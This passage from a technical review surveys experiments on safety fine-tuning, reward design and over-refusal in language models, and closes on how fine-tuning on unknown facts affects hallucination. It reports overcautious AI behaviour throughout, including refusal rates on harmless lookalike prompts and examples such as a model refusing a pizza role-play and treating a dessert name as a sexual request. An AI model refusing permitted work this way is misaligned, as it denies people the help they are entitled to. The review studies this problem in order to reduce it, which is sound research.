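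A fairer test replaced the matched examples with the looser rewrites. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, which is good evidence that the match itself matters. But harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%, so closer matching also led to more harmful answers. This increase was larger when the researchers used reinforcement learning with an automatic check for harmful answers, where matched examples cut refusals of the hard prompts from 98% to 57% but raised harmful compliance from 8% to 25%.

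Developers can also look for harmless examples that their own model tends to refuse. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests that are framed like attacks. The model answers each request four times. If at least one answer is not a refusal, the recipe keeps the request and uses that answer as the training example. An 8-billion-parameter model refused on 17.5% of attempts, and the recipe kept 91% of the requests. The model refused the other 9% all four times, a far larger share than if refusals were spread evenly across requests, and these requests account for about half of all the refusals. The recipe therefore discards the requests where the model most needs an example of a good answer.

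### Separating lookalikes inside the model

The formula for the ideal policy can't predict how training on one prompt affects another. Lu and colleagues approached this question through gradients. A gradient lists how much each of the network's parameters affects some quantity, here the log-probability of refusing. After a small training step of size η that makes refusal of prompt x more likely, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly

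change in log π(refusal | x′) ≈ η · ∇log π(refusal | x′) · ∇log π(refusal | x)

The product of the two gradients is large when the same parameters control refusal for both prompts. Suppose a step raises the log-probability of refusing "How can I kill a person?" by 0.1, and the product for the Python question is 80% as large as the first prompt's gradient multiplied by itself. The log-probability of refusing the Python question then rises by 0.08, making refusal about 8% more likely, even though no training example mentioned Python.

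Using a related measure, Lu and colleagues found that the model treated harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes as very similar both before and throughout safety tuning, and that refusals of both rose together. Before safety tuning, they therefore added contrastive training, which adjusts the network so that its internal activations differ more between two groups of prompts, in this case 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones. They then did the usual safety tuning with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

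The first figure in each cell below is the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that the model refused, and the second is the share of harmful prompts that it answered unsafely. The middle column shows the results after adding XSTest's harmless prompts directly to the SFT data.

| | Standard recipe | With lookalikes in the SFT data | With contrastive training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% / 28% | 31% / 23% | 17% / 19% |
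| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% / 5% | 47% / 5% | 29% / 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% / 7% | 41% / 9% | 15% / 9% |

Contrastive training reduced both over-refusal and harmful compliance in the smallest model, so at least part of that model's trade-off was avoidable. In the two larger models, it more than halved over-refusal, while harmful compliance rose by a point or two, which could be chance. However, GPT-4o-mini chose the standard recipe's answers slightly more often for the larger models, and Llama 3's score on a basic science test fell from 45% to 39%.

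In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (October 2026) examined where in the network harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes become confused. In Llama 2 7B, activations for the two were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in later layers. They also found that harmful examples all push the parameters in much the same few directions, which favour refusing the lookalikes over answering them.

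Their method, GOAL, uses a contrastive loss and removes the part of each lookalike update that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful examples. The training set had just 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers. The table shows how often each model refused OR-Bench's hard prompts.

| | Original chat model | Plain SFT on the 500 examples | GOAL |
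|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 42% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 34% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 41% | 27% |

After either kind of training, the models safely handled 96–97% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test. For the Llama 2 models, plain SFT on the same examples accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Both additions to plain SFT help, but a developer with an over-cautious model could get most of the benefit from better data alone. However, plain SFT made Gemma slightly worse on these prompts.

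Lookalikes in the SFT data helped a lot here but did little for Llama 3 in Lu's experiment, probably in part because they made up a fifth of the examples in the October study and only about 1% in Lu's. The October training set also drew on OR-Bench's hard prompts, though the researchers kept the ones used for testing separate. On OKTest, which supplied no training prompts, GOAL still reduced the Llama 2 7B model's refusals from 24% to 3%.

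### Training on character instead of harms

All of these methods depend on lists of harmful requests, which can never be complete. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3 8B to agree with 45 statements of desirable traits, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 statements expressing traits such as malice and sycophancy. During training, they disturbed the network's activations to favour the wrong reply, so that the right reply would become more stable.

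This training included no harmful requests, yet the model's failure rate on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. It answered 99% of a set of ordinary requests but refused 97.3% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement because a rival method that trains on thousands of harmful requests led to a 99.6% refusal rate. Cui and colleagues had measured a 69% refusal rate for Llama 3 8B without either kind of training, so trait training appears to have made over-refusal much worse.

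This result also shows a limit of the trigger explanation. The trait statements contain no harmful requests and no refusals, so the model can't have learned new triggers from them in the way Xue and colleagues describe. More likely, the training strengthened a tendency to refuse that Llama 3 already had.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so safety training can target the reasoning as well as the answer. SafeChain and R2D fine-tune models on examples of safe reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PreSafe, which instead trains the model to refuse harmful requests before any reasoning starts. PreSafe uses about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 ordinary requests, plus a training signal from a small classifier that has learned when a safer model refuses.

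The table averages results for six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's refusal table repeats SafeChain's harmful compliance rates from elsewhere in the paper, so the 55% comes from subtracting those rates from 100%.

| | Refused ordinary requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 9% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 7% | 55% |
| R2D | 47% | 90% |
| PreSafe | 10% | 95% |

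PreSafe has by far the best balance, and in tests on two models it also kept maths and science scores close to their original level. On plain requests, the examples alone cut harmful compliance in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 66% to 11%, and adding the classifier's signal lowered it to 5%. The signal helped much more on a harder set of disguised requests, where compliance was 54% without it and 19% with it.

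The ordinary requests came from Alpaca and did not resemble harmful ones, so refusing 10% of them would be a serious fault in a product. But one of the original models already refused 17%, which is hard to believe for everyday requests, so the judge may have counted other unhelpful answers as refusals.

### Refusal can be shallow

Refusal learned from examples can depend heavily on how an answer begins. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, and Xue and colleagues draw on Qi and colleagues (2024), who argue that safety training should reach "more than just a few tokens deep". Refusal training of this kind can make harmful answers less likely while leaving the model able to produce them.

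Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. SafeChain may be an example. It was meant to make models safer, but harmful compliance rose from 26% to 52% in the smaller of the two Qwen3 models and from 26% to 41% in the larger. A company that adapts a model for its own use should therefore measure the model's refusals again, even if the new training data has nothing to do with safety.

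Making refusal more robust could in principle increase over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a method that distributes safety training more widely across the network. Over-refusal rose slightly in one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and stayed level or fell slightly in the others.

### Small models, automatic graders and clear-cut prompts

The models in these training experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, partly because of cost and partly because of secrecy. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied how the structure of refusals in the training data affects over-refusal, and used mainly pretrained models because developers don't publish the safety data behind their finished ones. Larger models may need less help balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at learning both together,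 but Cui and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its balance of refusals.

Most of the studies also rely on automatic graders. Lu and Xue detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which takes little compute and is often accurate. Cui and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4's judgements for two models and found differences of only 1–2 percentage points. But searching for phrases doesn't measure the quality of an answer. One method that Lu and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-7B matched contrastive training on OR-Bench, yet GPT-4o-mini chose its answers over the standard recipe's only 36% of the time.

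The prompts are mostly short, and each is labelled harmless or harmful. A real dual-use request often has a good answer between full help and refusal, and Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary". The graders treat such answers inconsistently. If someone asks how to open a lock and the model only suggests calling a locksmith, XSTest's rules count that as a full refusal. Xue's phrase search would count it as compliance unless it included an apology, and if the request were on a list of harmful ones, this harmless suggestion would count as a successful attack.

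## Experiments on reward design for safety

Developers who use reinforcement learning can also change a model's refusals by changing what they reward. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, and some of their early policies learned stock replies that avoided harm but gave little help. From 2023, several teams scored the two qualities separately, and their experiments show how much the method of combining the scores matters.

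### Two reward models and a switch

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models, describes an early design with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Raters compared answers under different guidelines for each goal. The helpfulness model also learned from safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

On new helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the raters' choice 63% of the time and the safety model 56%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly better, at 65% to 63%. Bai and colleagues' single-goal reward models had done worse than chance on the other goal, so the mixed data probably helped.

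During reinforcement learning, each answer received only one of the two scores:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organizers set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The answer's reward is 0.21 if the prompt has a tag. Otherwise it is 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold. Meta rescaled the scores before training, but their order stays the same. Whether the policy learns to give such explanations therefore depends on the tag. The newsletter Interconnects criticized the design for having no good way to handle answers that score high on one quality and low on the other.

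The threshold flagged just over half of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt therefore had a fair chance of receiving its full helpfulness score. On tagged prompts, the reward usually didn't include helpfulness, so a careful partial answer had no advantage over a refusal with the same safety score. Meta's accuracy figures measure how well each reward model predicts raters' choices, not whether switching between the safety and helpfulness scores trains a better policy than a single combined score would.

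### How much safety data

Meta also varied the amount of safety data, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples to a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. It scored safety and helpfulness with its own reward models. As the safety data grew, the average safety score on risky prompts rose sharply and the very low scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score on ordinary prompts stayed the same.

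A steady average can hide a rise in over-refusal. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts, far too few to move an average. Meta therefore wrote 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The model refused these much more often, and the rate rose with the amount of safety data. Röttger and colleagues later independently found the same weakness using XSTest.

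In one example, the user asked the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and calls pineapple on it an abomination, then invited her out for a slice. The model trained on half the safety data played along, but the model trained on all of it declined to discuss pizza "in a professional setting" and objected to the word "abomination". The helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

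Another user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data described a spicy and sour Thai dish of fish or meat. The model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan. Safety training had replaced a hallucination with an over-refusal.

The safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mixture, close to the share at which Bianchi and colleagues' small models became over-cautious. In both experiments, adding more safety data barely hurt the model's responses to ordinary requests, but it traded helpfulness for safety on requests that resemble harmful ones.

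### A safety score with a meaningful zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University replaced the switch with a constraint. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers rated responses more consistently when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. If a prompt asks for a bomb recipe, for example, two raters can agree that the detailed answer is more helpful and more harmful, yet disagree about which answer is better overall.

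The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, and the harm labels and rankings trained a "cost model" that gives harmful answers higher scores. Its loss for a pair of answers has three terms:

loss = − log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

C is the cost, and each s is +1 if the crowdworker marked that answer harmful and −1 if not. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −1 adds 1.31. The labels give the scores a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot do, so the developer can set a limit on cost.

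Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on cost during training.

Researchers ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model with no safety training. From the second round on, they attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to its training data. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's.

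The final model also became more helpful. Based on ratings from pairwise human comparisons, its answers would beat Alpaca's an estimated 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the estimates are about 80% and 82%. Safe RLHF improved both qualities, but almost any safety training would have reduced harm in the starting model. The figures don't measure over-refusal of acceptable requests.

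Conventional RLHF, with a single overall preference for each pair, made the model notably more helpful but reduced harm much less. The team also tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. In GPT-4 evaluations, high and low weights each improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the adaptive method.

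This result is a little surprising, because the adaptive method also uses a weighted sum at every step. Its advantage may come from changing the weight during training, with strong pressure against harm at first and less once the model is safe. But the seven fixed weights are also far apart, and if β stays the same, a larger weight on cost weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The experiment gives good reason to adjust the weight automatically, but an untested fixed weight might work as well.

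### Written rules instead of overall ratings

OpenAI had a different problem with raters. When answers concerned self-harm, some annotators favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's instructions to raters into simple statements that a language model could check, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". The total reward was

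total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is mainly the grading model's probability that a statement, or a set of statements, is true of the answer. The weights w depend on the kind of response the policy calls for, so an apology might raise the reward when the model should refuse and lower it when the model should help.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write roughly four answers to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable. The loss for each pair of answers was max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better)), which is zero when the better answer's total is at least 1 higher. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights for each kind of response. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves to refine the grading model's instructions.

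The researchers compared three large models. The first used only helpfulness data. For the second, experienced annotators also rated answers to about 6,700 safety-related prompts from 1 to 7. The third used the rules on the same prompts. The researchers also selected unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| | Helpfulness data only | Human safety ratings | Rule-based rewards |
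|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (human evaluation) | 6.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Over-refusal (human evaluation) | 1.9% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Unsafe answers (automatic evaluation) | 13.0% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Over-refusal (automatic evaluation) | 2.2% | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| Unsafe answers on WildChat | 30.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The model trained with human ratings was the safest but refused too often. The model trained with rules was somewhat less safe but made far fewer needless refusals. Neither model is better on both counts, so one might conclude that the rules only shifted the balance between safety and needless refusals without improving the trade-off.

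A simple calculation suggests that the rules beat a random mixture of the first two models by a wide margin. Suppose a developer answered each request with one of those two models, chosen at random. In the human evaluation, using the second model 57% of the time would match the rules' 2.7% rate of unsafe answers, but would produce 9.5% over-refusal, compared with 3.0% for the rules. The automatic evaluation gives a similar result, with 9.9% over-refusal for the mixture and 5.1% for the rules. A random mixture is a weak baseline, however.

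Mu and colleagues instead summarize the balance with an F1 score, which combines the rate of safe answers and the rate of not over-refusing. In the human evaluation, the model trained with rules scored 97.1, the helpfulness-only model 95.8 and the model trained with human ratings 91.7. F1 gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, so the helpfulness-only model came second even though it had no safety data and answered 31% of the WildChat requests unsafely.

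The automatic evaluation uses the same statements as the reward, though on different prompts, so it could share the reward's mistakes. Other graders support the main result. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, classified 14% of the helpfulness-only model's WildChat answers as unsafe and 5% of the rule-trained model's. The human judges didn't know which model had written each answer, but they were members of the research team and saw only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal.

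The human ratings were also poorly balanced, a flaw that had little to do with the raters themselves. In the first attempt, the trained model refused every acceptable prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for acceptable prompts included a bad refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its data. The team added bad refusals and trained again to get the model in the table. Better-balanced ratings might have narrowed the gap further.

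The rules also improved other reward models. In medium-sized models, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points, while unsafe answers rose from under 1% to about 4%. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

The method depends on a capable grader. The largest grading model correctly judged 94% of the statements in the labelled set, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with weaker graders refused acceptable requests more often. Training on a larger share of prompts that called for refusal made the policy safer but also more likely to over-refuse. Even with a better reward, a developer still has to choose a balance between safety and over-refusal.

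### From refusing requests to limiting answers

The rules still began by classifying the request. If it asked for criminal advice, the ideal answer was only a short apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. This works poorly for dual-use requests.

OpenAI's reasoning models also have this problem. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, released in 2025, for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, using two different wordings. The model gave the details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

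OpenAI trained o3 with a method introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), in which a model learns the text of the company's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. To make the SFT examples, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model with access to the policy removes the unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. Meta had used a simpler version for Llama 2, generating answers with a safety instruction in the prompt and then training the model on those answers without the instruction.

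Yuan and colleagues kept this base and changed what the model learns to do with its reasoning. Under the older method, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. In safe-completion training, the SFT examples teach three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without usable detail when the topic is restricted but not forbidden;
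- a refusal with redirection, which explains briefly why the model can't help and suggests something constructive.

Reinforcement learning then uses the product of the helpfulness and safety scores as the reward. The safety score falls as violations become more severe, so a slightly too specific answer is penalized less than a complete set of instructions. The helpfulness score gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked.

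When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for a supplier. Those suggestions would not have raised its score under a reward that only checks whether the model refused.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime, which had called for refusing most requests for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy bases refusal on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may now outline common methods of car theft but not explain how to carry them out. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

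### The matched experiment

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completions. They had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and their data was otherwise the same.

Both models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and their helpfulness scores on malicious prompts were more than one point higher on a four-point scale.

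The large gain on malicious prompts may partly reflect the scale, which gives a plain refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety information 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. A model trained to add information and alternatives to its refusals should therefore gain a point or two on these prompts, even if few of the people asking want what it offers. The smaller gains on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence of whether the method reduces over-refusal.

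The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe answers, so they cover different sets of prompts for the two models. For example, if the refusal-trained model responds to a dual-use prompt with dangerous detail and the other model gives a careful partial answer, only the partial answer is counted. This could favour either model, depending on which prompts are left out.

Human ratings aren't subject to this selection. OpenAI took 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool, and three to five outside reviewers compared the safe-completion and refusal-trained models' answers to each one. The reviewers didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons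 and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the safe-completion model when asked which answer better balanced help against harm.

Yuan and colleagues treat the two models as equally safe, which is reasonable for a three-point gap. On that reading, the large gain in helpfulness came with no loss of safety, so the trade-off itself improved.

The one exception in the automatic grading was malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers. This is probably because a model that tries to offer something useful has more chances to reveal harmful information than one that stops after an apology.

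The researchers answer that these extra failures are probably mild, because a smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm. But that share can fall even if the number of serious failures stays the same. If four of a model's ten unsafe answers are serious, the share is 40%. Adding five mild failures lowers it to 27%. The human ratings are more convincing because they cover all answers, and reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe.

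The experiment compares two complete methods, so it doesn't separate the effects of using the three kinds of response in SFT, giving credit for useful alternatives and multiplying the scores. A weighted sum with the same SFT examples and credit for alternatives might have done nearly as well. OpenAI also designed the method, trained both models and wrote the policy behind the automatic safety grades. The models and prompts are internal to the company, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

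### o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to the automatic grader, GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for every kind of prompt. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, and they rated half as many of GPT-5's answers clearly unsafe as o3's.

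These differences are larger than those in the matched experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the training method, because GPT-5 also has a different architecture and training data and greater overall ability. A more capable model may be better at judging which details are dangerous, whatever reward it was trained with.

The two comparisons should stay separate because their safety results differed on biology. OpenAI tested all four models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, most of which could lead to dangerous detail. In the matched pair, the models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 was much safer than o3 and also more helpful. The reward alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5's extra safety, although the researchers suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better.

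GPT-5's failures on these prompts were also less serious. Of its unsafe answers, 3.7% could cause high harm and 11.0% moderate harm, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the ratio between the two models was even larger across all answers. Safe completion probably accounts for some of the difference in severity, because the matched pair showed a difference in the same direction.

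### Changing the weights and sampling several answers

Most of these studies compare one or two settings of a new reward with a baseline. Training a series of models with different reward weights shows the trade-off and whether a new method does better across the whole range of weights.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, used Bai and colleagues' data and a version of Alpaca-7B to compare policies with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. They adjusted the KL penalty coefficient, β, so that every policy had the same target distance from the starting model, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same β throughout.

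Takakura and colleagues assume that the finished system will use best-of-n sampling. Training on an ordinary weighted sum of rewards tends to produce similar compromise answers, which leaves little to choose between. They instead reward the policy for the best score within a group of answers on each quality, so it learns to produce varied answers.

The paper explains the idea with an artificial problem. Each answer is a number y between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². The first is highest at 0 and the second at 1. With equal weights, the best single answer is 0.5, which earns 0.75 on both. If the policy instead spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1, one random answer earns only 0.67 on average on each reward, but choosing the better of two random answers according to either reward earns an average of 0.83 on that reward.

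In the experiment with language models, the new method was again no better than the ordinary weighted sum without selection, but it did better on both qualities over the range of weights when there were four answers to choose from. Larger reward models scored the answers in place of human judges, so the result may reflect mistakes that those models share with the smaller ones used in training.

The method aims to produce one answer that is good when selected for helpfulness and another that is good when selected for harmlessness, and these may be different answers to the same prompt. To benefit from the improvement, a real system would also need a way to decide which quality matters for each request, or to select answers with a combined score. The hard decision about dual-use requests would then come after training instead of during it.

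### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Developers can score more in reasoning models, because a model can write harmful details in its reasoning even if it refuses in its final answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added four rewards for harmful prompts, based on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers safe, useful advice.

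The paper calls these rewards "verifiable", a word that usually describes checks such as running a program or comparing a number with the right answer. Here GPT-4o gave the safety scores, using guidelines that another language model wrote for each prompt. Such scores are easier to inspect than one overall preference, but they still depend on a model's judgement.

On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, training with a single safety reward made 99% of answers safe on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 98% for the full method, which uses four rewards. The main difference was in the reasoning. On a test of whether a model reasons correctly about the risk, the single reward scored 27% and the full method 78%. The two methods differ in more than their rewards, but the results of removing individual rewards from the full method support using separate ones.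 Without the reward for harmless content, safety on WildJailbreak fell to 66%. Without the reward for agreement, a combined score for safe reasoning and answers fell from 78 to 48.

Sun and colleagues also tried to keep safety training from reducing performance on mathematics and coding, a loss known as an alignment tax. At each training step they compute one gradient for safety and one for general reasoning. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety gradient that points against the reasoning gradient. If reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and the safety update is (−1, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2).

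The correction is guaranteed to preserve reasoning only for very small steps, and its measured benefit was modest. Without it, the model scored 90.6% on 500 mathematics problems instead of 93.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The full method kept the model's average on five general tests within a point of the original. The team also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score for reasoning about risk rose from 38% to 73%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by just over a point.

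At first, this training caused severe over-refusal. The researchers then added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and rewarded the model for recognizing that these requests were safe and answering them well. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average results on two sets of harmful requests and three sets of harmless ones. STAR-1, a rival method, uses SFT on examples of safe reasoning.

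| | Original model | STAR-1 | SAVeR² without harmless prompts | Full SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 48% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5% | 35% | 48% | 22% |

The full method beats STAR-1 on both measures. Adding harmless prompts to training more than halved over-refusal but raised unsafe answers by three percentage points. If each request went at random to either the original model or the version trained without harmless prompts, in proportions that gave 4% unsafe answers, the pair would refuse about 45% of harmless requests. The added rewards therefore improved the trade-off.

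The full method was safer than the original model but refused many more harmless requests. In the test drawn from FalseReject, it refused 39% of them, compared with 8% for the original model, even though the full method's harmless training prompts came from the same collection.

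## Experiments on fine-tuning data and hallucination

SFT examples teach a model when to refuse, but they also state facts, some of which the model may never have learned in pretraining. Since 2021, several researchers have argued that imitating answers containing such facts teaches a model to assert things it doesn't know.

### The imitation hypothesis

Leo Gao made an early version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning means training a policy to imitate demonstrations, as SFT does. A demonstrator who has looked up a date states it confidently. The demonstration doesn't include the lookup, so the best the model can do is guess a date and state it just as confidently. When the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model learns to answer as if it knew less, or to use a calculator for sums it could do unaided. Gao thought this opposite problem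 was generally less dangerous.

John Schulman of OpenAI made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, and *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) spells it out. If a training example contains a fact the model has already learned, it teaches the model to answer from stored facts. If the fact is new, the model may memorize this one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may learn to invent plausible answers to similar questions. Developers can't easily avoid examples with new facts because they don't know which facts the model has already learned.

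Goldberg concluded that models need reinforcement learning because it would give invented answers low scores. This works only if the scorer recognizes those answers as invented, and human raters often don't.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One reader cited InstructGPT, whose SFT-only model invented information less often than the RLHF version, but that comparison used tasks with a source text, where the hypothesis predicts no harm. Another asked why a model whose parameters are all being trained wouldn't simply learn the new facts, which is a question that takes an experiment to answer.

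### Testing the effect of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained all the parameters of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions such as "Where was this person born?". Before training, they tested which questions the model could already answer. They prompted it with each question after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most probable next token and 16 generated by random sampling. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

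| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

The "unknown" label was reliable: after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly.

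Gekhman and colleagues then built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model for 50 passes over the data, enough for it to reproduce every training answer. They also recorded results with early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scores best on a separate set of questions. In this experiment, that version came after five to ten passes.

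The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, it gave the training answer for most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. The next table shows accuracy for models trained on a single category. The last column covers only the test questions that the original model had always answered correctly.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, full fitting | Highly known questions, full fitting |
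|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After full training on facts it did not know, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had previously answered reliably. Training worked best with facts the model could answer only some of the time, probably because they gave it practice at recalling facts that were hard to retrieve.

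A regression across all the mixtures and training lengths summarizes the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of known examples fitted) − 8.3 · (share of unknown examples fitted)

Each share is a fraction of the whole training set. For a dataset of half known and half unknown examples, the predicted accuracy after fitting every example is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. If training stops when the model has fitted known examples equal to 45% of the dataset and unknown examples equal to 5%, the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. The measured accuracies were higher, at 38.8% after full fitting and 43.0% with early stopping, but the difference between the two was similar to the predicted difference.

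When the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained for just as long, accuracy barely fell, so long training alone doesn't explain the loss. The unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, but by at most 6 points instead of 14.

This experiment uses accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. No test fact appeared in training, so a fall in accuracy means the model now gives wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. But the models trained on these answers had no examples of abstention and answered every question, so their accuracy can't measure whether they became more likely to guess about things they never knew. A different experiment tests that original concern more directly.

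### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

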